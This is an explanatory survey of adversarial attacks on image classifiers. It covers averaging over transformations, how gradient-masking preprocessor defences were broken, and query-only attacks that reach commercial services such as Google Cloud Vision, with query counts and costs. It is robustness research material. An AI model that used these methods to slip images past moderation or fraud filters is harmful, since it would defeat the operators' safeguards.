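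An attacker who expects no shift uses the fine weights. Changing every pixel by ε lowers the margin by 1,000 × 0.01 × ε, so an ε just over 0.02, or about 5 steps out of 255, flips the label. If a preprocessor shifts the row by one pixel half of the time, each pixel is multiplied by a fine weight of +0.01 in one case and −0.01 in the other. The fine weights then average to zero, and EOT can use only the coarse weights. The attacker must darken the left half and lighten the right half, which lowers the margin by only 1,000 × 0.002 × ε. The label now flips once ε exceeds 0.1, or about 26 steps, which is five times the change needed without the shift.

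The cat images fit this pattern. Lu and colleagues thought that most people would miss the slight blurring of the fur in the version that survived zooming, but that the version that also survived rotation had obviously been tampered with. Averaging also has a limit, because no perturbation survives a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, as the 2018 version of Athalye's paper points out. Such a transformation would also stop the classifier from recognising ordinary images.

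### One perturbation, several labels

An attacker can also exploit the sensitivity to transformations instead of averaging it away. Tan, Cai and Asif (2024), in *Transform-Dependent Adversarial Attacks*, computed single perturbations that produce a different chosen label for each transformation. The attacker picks a list of transformations g₁, g₂, g₃ and a label for each, t₁, t₂, t₃, and then minimises the sum of the losses:

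L(g₁(x′), t₁) + L(g₂(x′), t₂) + L(g₃(x′), t₃), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

One of the labels may be correct. In one example from Tan and colleagues, the classifier labels the image correctly at its original size but gives it two different wrong labels at half and double size. They also averaged over a small range around each setting, as in EOT, to make the effect less fragile.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three image sizes (about half, full and one and a half times the original), ResNet-50 gave the chosen label 95% of the time on average, and the vision transformer ViT-L/16 did so 73% of the time. For three JPEG qualities (20, 50 and 80), the averages were 94% and 79%. These are white-box results for transformations that the attacker selected beforehand. Resizing or compression can therefore trigger an attack as well as disable it, so a correct label at one size is poor evidence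 that an image is harmless.

### Preprocessors as a defence

If small changes undo ordinary attacks, a developer might apply such changes to every incoming image. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, put five preprocessors in front of a ResNet-50:

- Cropping and rescaling: the classifier averages its answers over 30 random crops.
- Bit-depth reduction: each colour value is rounded to one of eight levels.
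- JPEG compression at quality 75.
- Total variance minimisation: the preprocessor drops pixels at random and rebuilds the smoothest image that agrees with the rest.
- Image quilting: the preprocessor replaces small patches of the image with similar patches from a collection of a million clean ones.

The network labelled 76% of unaltered images correctly, and the attacks fooled it on nearly every image. It labelled 40–60% of the attacked images correctly with random crops, and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Retraining the network on transformed images raised its accuracy further. When Guo and colleagues combined several preprocessors and used a network other than the one under attack, accuracy stayed at about 71%.

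In these tests, the attacker did not know about the preprocessor. Guo and colleagues argued that knowing would not help much, because quilting and total variance minimisation have no usable gradient to backpropagate through and make random choices that the attacker can't predict. They recommended that a defence have both properties.

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) relied on randomness alone. Its preprocessor resizes a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at a random position on a black square 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The preprocessor, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second among 107 entries in a 2017 defence competition.

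They tested attackers who anticipated the defence to different degrees. The table gives Inception v3's accuracy with the random preprocessor, on images it had labelled correctly before the attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack iteratively searches for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that works. FGSM had a budget of 10 steps.

| What the attacker planned for | Carlini–Wagner | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| No preprocessor | 96.9% | 52.4% |
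| One fixed size and position | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 fixed combinations of size and position | 62.9% | 32.8% |

Planning an attack for a single version was of no use, because the random version almost always differed from it. In a separate test, enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. But planning for just 21 of the 12,528 versions helped the attacker a great deal. Xie and colleagues called an attack on all 12,528 "computationally impossible" and warned that it might never converge.

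### How approximate gradients defeated these defences

EOT works with a fresh sample at each step, without trying all 12,528 versions. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used it against Xie and colleagues' preprocessor with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy fell from the 32.8% in the table to 0%. The attack also produced the chosen wrong label for every image, even though they counted a success only if the classifier was wrong on all ten random draws.

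Preprocessors without a usable gradient needed another technique. For example, the bit-depth reduction rounds a pixel value of 120 down to 109, and a value must reach 128 before it rounds up to the next level, 146. Changing the pixel from 120 to 121 doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero. This gives a gradient attack no information that raising the pixel by eight would raise the classifier's input by 37.

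Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real preprocessor g when computing the classifier's answer, but pretends during backpropagation that g leaves the image unchanged. In symbols, the attack replaces the gradient that it can't compute with one that it can:

gradient of L(g(x), y) with respect to x ≈ gradient of L(z, y) with respect to z, at z = g(x)

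In the example, if a brighter pixel would raise the loss, the attack keeps raising the value from 120 until the rounded value jumps at 128. The approximation is reasonable because a preprocessor has to keep the image looking nearly the same for the classifier to recognise it. The individual gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps, but the errors tend to even out. For a preprocessor or network layer that changes its input more drastically, the attacker substitutes another smooth function that resembles it. The attacker must use this function only for backpropagation. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also used it to compute the classifier's answer, the attack became far less effective or failed completely.

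Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke each of Guo and colleagues' preprocessors in this way. EOT was enough for random crops, and BPDA was enough for rounding and JPEG. Quilting and total variance minimisation needed both. Accuracy for the strongest of these defences fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered. However, they gave the attacker full knowledge of the preprocessor, and they acknowledge that quilting may be harder to break for an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

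Both defences had relied on gradient masking, which leaves adversarial examples in place but stops the gradient from pointing towards them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the one from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

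Test results can reveal masked gradients. A white-box attack should do at least as well as an attack without access to the gradient, and an iterative attack at least as well as a single-step one. Random search within the budget should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A much larger budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited one should bring it to 100%, because the attacker could then replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist, and the defence is weaker than it looks. Xie and colleagues' results failed one of these checks, since one-step FGSM caused more errors than the iterative Carlini–Wagner attack. The comparison is imperfect, because the Carlini–Wagner attack stops at the smallest perturbation that works, while FGSM uses its whole budget.

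### More randomness, or an unexpected transformation

Random preprocessors remain vulnerable to BPDA and EOT. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) tested three of them: Guo and colleagues' random crops, a vote over randomly altered copies of the image, and a method of their own that adds random noise before reducing the colour depth or smoothing the image. All three helped against attackers who did not know about the defence, but failed against BPDA and EOT.

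Adding more randomness forced these attacks to take more steps or use larger perturbations. Sharad and colleagues conclude that random preprocessors could still be useful where an attacker has little time or a tight budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reject the argument about time because, in their view, a defence is no more robust if it makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one. Forcing attackers to use larger perturbations does help, but only to a limited extent. Results for fixed preprocessors were similar in 2025, when Räber and colleagues found that JPEG compression gave almost no protection once the attack took it into account.

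All these successful attacks were designed for the transformation they faced. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) examined what happens when the attacker prepares for the wrong one. They studied segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the image as a whole, and measured how much of its normal score a network kept under attack.

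Image size alone made a large difference. A perturbation computed at half size cut the network's score to 18% of normal at that size, but left it at 100% of normal at full size. A perturbation computed for three sizes at once cut the score to between 17% and 20% of normal at each of them.

Arnab and colleagues then tried four random preprocessors: JPEG compression, blur, colour changes and conversion to greyscale. JPEG and blur gave the most protection against an attack that ignored the preprocessing. When the attack averaged gradients over ten random draws and treated JPEG as if it left the image unchanged, JPEG and blur helped only marginally and the other two didn't help at all.

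Perturbations built against one preprocessor did not always work against another. Those built against JPEG or blur did poorly when the network converted images to greyscale or changed their colours. Those built against greyscale conversion carried over best to the other preprocessors, even though greyscale had initially given less protection than JPEG or blur. One possible reason is that greyscale conversion largely cancels colour differences, such as those made by raising red and lowering green, so a perturbation built against it has to avoid relying on them. Arnab and colleagues leave open why these perturbations carried over best, and whether any perturbation could survive transformations that the attacker had not planned for.

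## How much harder is an attack when only the classifier's answers are visible?

All the attacks that broke the defences in the previous section used exact or approximate gradients. In 2018 Ilyas and colleagues measured what an attacker can do without them, by submitting images and reading the classifier's answers. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 and varied how much the classifier revealed. Each image had a random target class and a budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255.

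| What the classifier returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for all 1,000 classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 | 6 minutes |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 | 28 minutes |
| The top label alone | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 | 25 hours |

The success rates come from 1,000 images, or 100 for the label-only attack. The costs assume Clarifai's 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries. The times assume 1,800 requests a minute, the limit on Google's vision service according to *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019).

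Hiding every probability except the top one meant the attack needed about four times as many queries to the classifier. Hiding that probability too, so that only the label was visible, multiplied the number of queries by another 54.

Some images took far more queries than the median. An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), reported the mean instead, which was 24,780 queries when the attacker saw all the probabilities and 104,342 when the attacker saw only the top ten.

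### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

To estimate the gradient from visible probabilities, Ilyas and colleagues add faint random noise to the whole image and query the classifier. They then subtract the same noise from the original image and query again. After several such pairs, they compute

gradient ≈ average over i of uᵢ × [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

Here P(t | x) is the probability of the target class t, and σ is a small number, set to 0.001 in the tests. Each uᵢ is an image-sized array of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

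To see why this works, write g for the true gradient, and g·u for the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of u. Adding σu to the image changes the probability by about σ(g·u), and subtracting it changes the probability by about −σ(g·u). The difference between the two answers, divided by 2σ, is therefore about g·u, the slope in direction u. Multiplying this slope by u gives an image-sized array again. Its entry for pixel value j is

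gⱼuⱼ² + uⱼ × (the sum of gₖuₖ over all other pixel values k)

Over many random directions, uⱼ² averages 1 and each product uⱼuₖ averages 0. Only gⱼ remains.

The three-pixel image from the first section has a margin of 0.4, and the true gradient of that margin is (0.02, −0.01, 0.03). Suppose the attacker can calculate the margin from the scores but doesn't know the gradient. For simplicity, the directions contain only 1 and −1, and σ is one pixel step.

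| Direction u | Margin at x + u | Margin at x − u | Half the difference | Multiplied by u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.04 | (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) |
| (1, −1, 1) | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.06 | (0.06, −0.06, 0.06) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.38 | 0.42 | −0.02 | (−0.02, −0.02, 0.02) |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

The average of the last column is (0.02, −0.01, 0.03), exactly the true gradient. The top two rows alone average (0.05, −0.01, 0.05), which has the wrong sizes but the right signs. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs, so four queries are enough to make the same move as FGSM.

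Ilyas and colleagues ran PGD with the estimated gradient instead of the real one. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this kind of estimate as still widely used.

The method can also be combined with EOT, but this takes many queries. In the 2017 version, keeping ten images adversarial under rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction took an average of 3.78 million queries per image, with twice the usual budget.

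### Why testing one pixel at a time costs more

The obvious alternative is to estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each pixel value in turn. An image for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so a single gradient would take 536,406 queries, at two per value. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient. Their median attack took 231 steps and 11,550 queries in total, about 2% of the number needed for one pixel-by-pixel gradient.

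If all pixel values matter equally, an estimate from 25 pairs gets the sign right for about 50.4% of them, hardly better than guessing. But with 268,203 values, about 2,000 more move in the right direction than in the wrong one. With the same 50 queries, a pixel-by-pixel attacker learns the right direction for only 25 values. If both attackers move values by the same amount, the step based on random noise has about 80 times the effect. Each step uses fresh noise, so the errors tend to cancel over the course of the attack while the small advantage adds up.

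Earlier attacks reduced the number of queries the pixel-by-pixel method needs by updating only some of the pixels at a time. Ilyas and colleagues estimate that their method needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than these attacks, but they didn't compare them directly because the earlier work limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbation instead of the largest change to any pixel.

### When only the top few scores are visible

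A photograph of skiers will probably get no visible score for "dog", so the attacker has nothing to raise. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from a photograph of a dog, which the classifier already labels "dog", and gradually turning it into the photograph of skiers. The attack clips the dog image so that no pixel value differs from the skiers by more than 0.5, half the full range. It then repeats these steps:

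1. Estimate the gradient of the probability of "dog" and move the image to raise that probability.
2. If "dog" has dropped out of the visible list, try a smaller move.
3. If even the smallest move fails, go back to the last image that worked, loosen the limit a little and shrink it more slowly from then on.
4. Otherwise, tighten the limit by 0.001 and clip the image again.

The attack ends when the limit reaches 0.05 and "dog" is the top label. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 takes at least 450 rounds, or 22,500 queries for the gradients alone, which is almost half the median of 49,624 queries.

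### When only the label is visible

In the toy example, the margins in the table above range from 0.34 to 0.46, so an attacker who saw only labels could not tell these images apart.

The label-only attack replaces the missing score with a measure of how stable the label is. Ilyas and colleagues explain that the more adversarial an image is, the more likely its noisy copies are to be adversarial too. They submit 50 copies of the image, each with different faint noise, and count how many get the target label. If 30 do, the substitute score is 0.6. If a change to the image raises the count to 35, the score rises to 0.7, and the attacker knows the change helped. When a service returns several labels in ranked order, the score also rises if the target label ranks higher.

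This only works close to the boundary between two classes. Further away, all 50 copies get the same label, so the score stays at 0 or 1. The attack therefore starts from an image of the target class and tightens the limit as before, which keeps the image near the boundary.

Each substitute score takes 50 queries and each gradient takes 50 scores, so one gradient takes 2,500 queries. That is 50 times as many as when the probability is visible, close to the 54-fold difference between the two medians.

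The noise in these tests was also extremely faint, at most a quarter of one pixel step. If an attacker adds it to whole-number pixel values and saves the image as an 8-bit file, rounding removes it. Attacking a service that accepts only 8-bit files would therefore require stronger noise.

### The attack on Google Cloud Vision

Google's service was a harder target than Inception v3. The service had thousands of classes and no published list of them. The number of labels it returned varied, and its confidence scores did not behave like probabilities.

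Ilyas and colleagues used the top-few-scores attack on a photograph of skiers that Google labelled "skiing" and "ski", and arbitrarily chose "dog" as the target label. The attack started from a photograph that Google labelled as a dog and ended with an image that looked like the skiers, but the service returned "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. It also returned "snow" at 84%, "arctic" at 70% and "winter" at 67%, so it still recognised much of the scenery while mislabelling the main subject.

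The 2017 version also describes an untargeted attack on a photograph of a rifle. The attack lowered the highest score among all gun-related labels, so that the service could not replace "weapon" with "firearm".

Both attacks needed a budget of 0.1, twice that of the laboratory tests, and each involved only one photograph. They show that a commercial service could be fooled this way, but not how often. If the skier attack took as many queries as the median laboratory attack of its kind, it would have cost about $119 at Clarifai's price. That is affordable for someone who needs one particular image, but altering a thousand images would cost about $119,000.

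### Walking along the boundary

Other label-only attacks do without a substitute score. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that already has a wrong label and moves it closer to the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be pure noise. For a targeted one, it is a photograph of the target class. Each round works as follows:

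1. Move the image a little in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same.
2. Move it slightly towards the original.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts the size of its moves as it goes. Near a fairly flat boundary, about half of the random sideways moves should leave the image with the wrong label. If far fewer do, the moves are too large.

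On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found smaller perturbations than the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack, but it needed 1.2 million queries per image to converge. It needed far fewer to produce a convincing image. In one example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly looked like a cat to people, but the network still labelled it "dalmatian". The number of queries such an attack needs therefore depends heavily on how small the perturbation has to be.

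Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two Clarifai services, which identified brands and celebrities. They used only the top name and ignored the scores. Some images needed changes as small as those that fooled the ImageNet networks, but most needed changes roughly 100 to 300 times as large, and the noise was sometimes slightly visible.

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, gets more out of each query. The Boundary Attack discards a random move that fails, although the failure shows which way the boundary lies. HopSkipJump uses the failures as well:

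1. Repeatedly halve the gap between an image with a wrong label and the original, until the image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Try many small random changes from there and record which of them give a wrong label.
3. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The result points away from the correct class.
4. Move in that direction, then return to step 1.

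In the toy classifier, three labels can be enough to find the sign of each component of the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Suppose the image lies exactly on the boundary. The changes (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1) raise the margin and give the correct label, while (1, 1, −1) lowers it and gives the wrong one. The change (1, −1, −1) runs along the boundary and gives no information. Step 3 adds up −(1, 1, 1), −(1, −1, 1) and +(1, 1, −1), which makes (−1, 1, −3). This has the same signs as the fastest direction, (−2, 1, −3).

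Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks against a ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median ℓ2 length of the perturbation. For images of this size, changing every pixel value by about one step out of 255 gives a length of 1.5.

| Goal | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
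| Any wrong label | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| A chosen wrong label | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| A chosen wrong label | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump needed a perturbation 13 times as long to produce a chosen wrong label as to produce any wrong label. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the attack starts from an arbitrary image of the target class and may get stuck far from the original image.

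### Random search with squares

Score-based attacks can also work without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, trying a random change and keeping it if it lowers the margin. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving every colour value in each stripe up or down by the full budget. It then picks a square at random and sets the change in each colour channel inside it to the full budget, up or down. The squares start at about 50 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image and shrink over time.

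Square changes work well against convolutional networks because the networks' filters process small square windows of the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square completely fills more of these windows than any other shape. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 73 queries with squares, but 401 when it changed the same number of pixels scattered at random, each in its own direction.

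These figures are for untargeted attacks with a budget of 0.05:

| Victim | Failures | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 31 | 1 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means that the opening stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

On Inception v3, Square Attack needed a median of 24 queries, compared with 11,550 for Ilyas and colleagues' attack. Both had the same budget and access to the classifier's full scores. Much of the gap comes from the goal, since Square Attack could succeed with any wrong label, while the other attack had to produce a specific one. Bandits, a later attack that estimates gradients, is a fairer comparison because it was also untargeted in these tests. It needed a median of 218 queries, about nine times as many as Square Attack.

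Random search also gets around masked gradients, so an attacker who sees less of the classifier can do better than one with full access when the gradient is misleading. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits with an ℓ2 budget of 2. PGD, with full access and 100 random starts, reduced the network's accuracy to 59.8%, while Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 16.7%.

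### Query counts in 2025 and 2026

Untargeted attacks that use the classifier's scores have continued to need only tens or low hundreds of queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that powerful score-based attacks need only dozens of queries, while label-only attacks need thousands. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) still compares newer search methods with Square Attack's 2019 results. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 73 queries would cost about 18 cents.

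Label-only attacks have improved much more. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the original Boundary Attack needed over 100,000 queries to find minimal perturbations reliably on datasets such as ImageNet, and later methods cut that number by a factor of roughly 10 to 1,000.

One family of these methods looks for the direction in which the boundary is nearest to the original image. If the boundary is 10 units away in the current direction, the attacker tests a new direction by querying the image 10 units along it. A wrong label means that the boundary is nearer in the new direction, so one query is enough to compare the two. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, which carries over part of the earlier steps. One version, ARS-OPT-S, also draws the random directions from a space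 of 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203, so each query gives more information about each dimension.

In a targeted attack, even finding a direction that leads to the target class is hard. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, towards a photograph of the target class. On ImageNet, only 10% of these directions reached the target class, compared with 0.5% of directions based on unrelated photographs. GuidedRay therefore rotates, crops or recolours the target photograph to produce many directions, and tests each with one query. When a direction works, the attack flips blocks of pixels between "up" and "down" and keeps the flips that bring the boundary closer.

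The table gives label-only results from both teams.

| Source | Victim | Goal | Budget | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Inception-v4 (ImageNet) | Chosen label | None; smallest ℓ2 length | 20,000 | Mean length 7.38, against 19.52 for HopSkipJump |
| Xu and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14 (ImageNet) | Any wrong label | ℓ2, equal to about 8 steps per value | 10,000 | 30.7% success, or 78.8% with two surrogates |
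| Yuan and colleagues | DenseNet-121 (ImageNet) | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% success, or 77.4% with 30 target photographs |
| Yuan and colleagues | ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 5,000 | 81.0% success |
| Yuan and colleagues | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | Chosen label | ℓ∞, 0.03 | 5,000 | 5.7% success |

GuidedRay's 5,000 queries are about 1/540 of the 2.7 million queries reported in 2018, but its limit on image changes for ImageNet is four times as large. That limit, 0.2, lets a pixel value change by 51 steps out of 255, which is easy to see. Even so, with one target photograph, the attack failed on most images.

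The results for Inception-v4 can be compared more closely with those from 2018. Changing every value by 0.05 in an image of this size gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 25.9. ARS-OPT-S reduced its average perturbation to about that length after 6,000 queries. The comparison is only approximate, because an ℓ2 attack may change some pixels by more than 0.05 and Inception-v4 is a different network from Inception v3. It still suggests that a targeted label-only attack now takes thousands of queries instead of millions. At the 2018 price, 6,000 queries would cost about $14 instead of $6,480.

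The difficulty also depends on whether the attacker has surrogate models and how the classifier was trained. Gradients from two surrogates more than doubled the success rate on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut GuidedRay's success rate from 81.0% to 5.7%.

A query count also gives every query equal weight, though some may be riskier for the attacker than others. Chen and colleagues point out that a service could treat a burst of similar images as fraud and block it. A moderation service might likewise suspend an account after a few forbidden images but accept any number of harmless ones. *Rewriting the Budget* adapts label-only attacks to such cases by minimising a weighted total in which riskier queries count for more, so an attack may make more queries overall to avoid the risky ones.

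## What does an unknown preprocessing step cost the attacker?

Most of the query counts in the previous section come from tests where the classifier receives exactly the pixels the attacker submits. A deployed system usually crops, resizes or compresses an image first, and an attacker who sees only labels can't see that step. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how much preprocessing weakens label-only attacks and how much of their effectiveness an attacker can recover.

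### Changes that never reach the classifier

Preprocessors discard information, so many different images become the same processed image. If a system crops off the border, for example, no change to the border can affect the label. A label-only attack compares the labels of many nearly identical images. When two of them become identical after preprocessing, the second query gives the attacker no new information. The attacker also wastes part of the perturbation on pixels that never reach the classifier.

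Sitawarin and colleagues consider an image of two by two pixels, a preprocessor that keeps only the top-left pixel, and a classifier that labels that pixel dark or light, with the boundary halfway between 0 and 1. They show that an attacker who knows which pixel is kept can flip the label of a fully dark image by changing that pixel by 0.5, however many pixels the preprocessor discards. An attacker who doesn't know might change all four pixels by 0.5. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, twice as long for the same effect.

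### How much longer the perturbation becomes

Sitawarin and colleagues ran their main tests on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using 1,000 random images and 5,000 queries per image. They ran four attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and QEBA. Sign-OPT searches for the direction in which the boundary is nearest, and QEBA is a relative of HopSkipJump that draws its random changes at a lower resolution. They tried several settings for each attack and kept the best. The table gives the mean ℓ2 length of HopSkipJump's perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The "informed" attack, described below, accounts for the preprocessor.

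| Preprocessor | Any wrong label: ordinary | Any wrong label: informed | Chosen label: ordinary | Chosen label: informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 | 171.6 | 40.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |

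The abstract reports a loss of "up to seven×". The introduction gives the example of a rise from 3.7 to 28.5, which matches the result for nearest-neighbour resizing with HopSkipJump's default settings. Tuning reduces that loss to a factor of 4.6, but with bilinear resizing the loss is still sevenfold after tuning.

More queries don't make up for not knowing the preprocessing step. When Sitawarin and colleagues gave QEBA up to 50,000 queries, its perturbations stopped shrinking noticeably after about 10,000, and the ordinary version's perturbations remained larger than those of the version that used knowledge of the preprocessing.

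Nearest-neighbour resizing copies some pixels and drops the rest, so counting pixels is enough to predict how much of the perturbation is lost. Going from 1,024 to 224 pixels across keeps about one pixel in 21, which is (1,024/224)². If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the image, about 1/21 of its squared length reaches the classifier, and its length shrinks by the square root of that ratio, a factor of 4.57. The perturbation must have a length of 3.6 when it reaches the classifier, so the attacker has to start with 3.6 × 4.57, or about 16.5, which matches the measured value.

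Sitawarin and colleagues make this calculation only for cropping, but it also fits their other results for nearest-neighbour resizing. It predicts 8.2 for images 512 pixels wide, where they measured 8.1, and 147 for the targeted attack at 1,024 pixels, where they measured 153.

Bilinear resizing weakens the attack more because each new pixel is a weighted average of four old ones. Random changes to neighbouring pixels partly cancel when averaged, like the alternating pattern in the earlier toy classifier.

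### A longer perturbation is not always a more visible one

Part of this loss arises because the ℓ2 length of a perturbation grows with the number of pixels, even when the average change per value stays the same. A perturbation of length 3.6 on a 224-pixel image and one of length 16.5 on a 1,024-pixel image, which has 21 times as many pixels, both change each value by roughly 2.4 steps out of 255. Measured by change per value, nearest-neighbour resizing does not increase the size of the ordinary attack's perturbation, and bilinear resizing increases it by about 55% instead of a factor of seven.

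Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) use such a measure in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, dividing the perturbation's length by the ratio of the two image widths. They attacked a ResNet-50 that received images shrunk from 672 to 224 pixels. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median perturbation was 0.94 on the classifier alone and 0.82 on the whole system, so by this measure ignoring the resizing step did not weaken the attack. An attack that took account of resizing reached 0.28. Without the division by three, the whole-system figures are about 2.5 for the ordinary attack and 0.84 for the informed one. Compared with 0.94 on the classifier alone, the ordinary attack again needs a much larger perturbation, while the informed attack needs about the same.

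The two teams' results therefore agree. An attacker who does not know how a system resizes images mainly loses the chance to hide the perturbation in a small fraction of the pixels.

### Attacking the image that the classifier sees

An attacker who knows how the system crops or resizes images can avoid that step while searching for an adversarial image. Suppose the system accepts images of any size and resizes them to 224 pixels. The attacker can shrink the photograph to 224 pixels first and submit altered copies of the smaller image. Resizing leaves these copies unchanged, so an ordinary label-only attack works as it would on the classifier alone.

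The result is a small adversarial image, but the attacker needs a full-size one. The last step is to find the smallest change δ to the original photograph x that produces the small image z after preprocessing:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) = z

Here g is the preprocessor. For cropping, the attacker only has to put the original border back. For nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker changes only the pixels that the system keeps. Other common resizing methods compute weighted averages, so the condition becomes a set of linear equations, and a standard formula gives the shortest solution. Suppose a new pixel is the plain average of two old ones and has to rise by 4 steps. Raising both old pixels by 4 gives a change of length 5.7, while raising one by 8 gives a change of length 8, so the shortest solution raises both.

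Knowing the preprocessor mattered more than the choice of attack. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the weakest attack that used this knowledge, Sign-OPT, needed an image change of length 5.8, while the best attack without it needed 16.5.

A weakness of the method is that it looks for the smallest change to the shrunken image, which may not correspond to the smallest change to the original. When bilinear resizing reduced images only from 256 to 224 pixels, the informed HopSkipJump did worse than the ordinary one (6.1 against 5.1).

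### Rounding and JPEG

This shortcut fails when the preprocessor rounds values, as JPEG compression and quantisation (reducing the number of colour levels) both do. Label-only attacks change the image in small steps, and rounding erases most of those steps.

Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built a second attack that works on the original image. It draws random changes as HopSkipJump does, but runs its own copy of the preprocessor on each changed image before submitting it. It estimates the direction of the boundary from the change that remains after preprocessing instead of the one it drew, which steers the search towards changes that reach the classifier. The attack then backpropagates through a smooth approximation of the preprocessor, much as BPDA does, to work out how to change the original pixels.

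The next table gives the mean lengths for untargeted HopSkipJump, which needs 3.6 without a preprocessor.

| Preprocessor | Ordinary attack | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit colour (256 levels) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 6-bit colour (64 levels) | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| 4-bit colour (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 100 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

These preprocessors don't change the size of the image, so the longer perturbations here do mean larger changes per pixel.

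The first row matters for almost every real system, because ordinary image files store 8-bit values. With its default settings, HopSkipJump needed an image change of length 29.1 against 8-bit rounding. Using much larger steps, which rounding is less likely to erase, reduced the length to 5.0. A developer who tested only the default settings would greatly overestimate the system's robustness.

At JPEG quality 60, the informed attack needed less than half the perturbation it needed with no preprocessor. A likely reason is that rounding can enlarge a change as well as erase it. In the earlier example, raising a pixel by 8 steps raised the classifier's input by 37.

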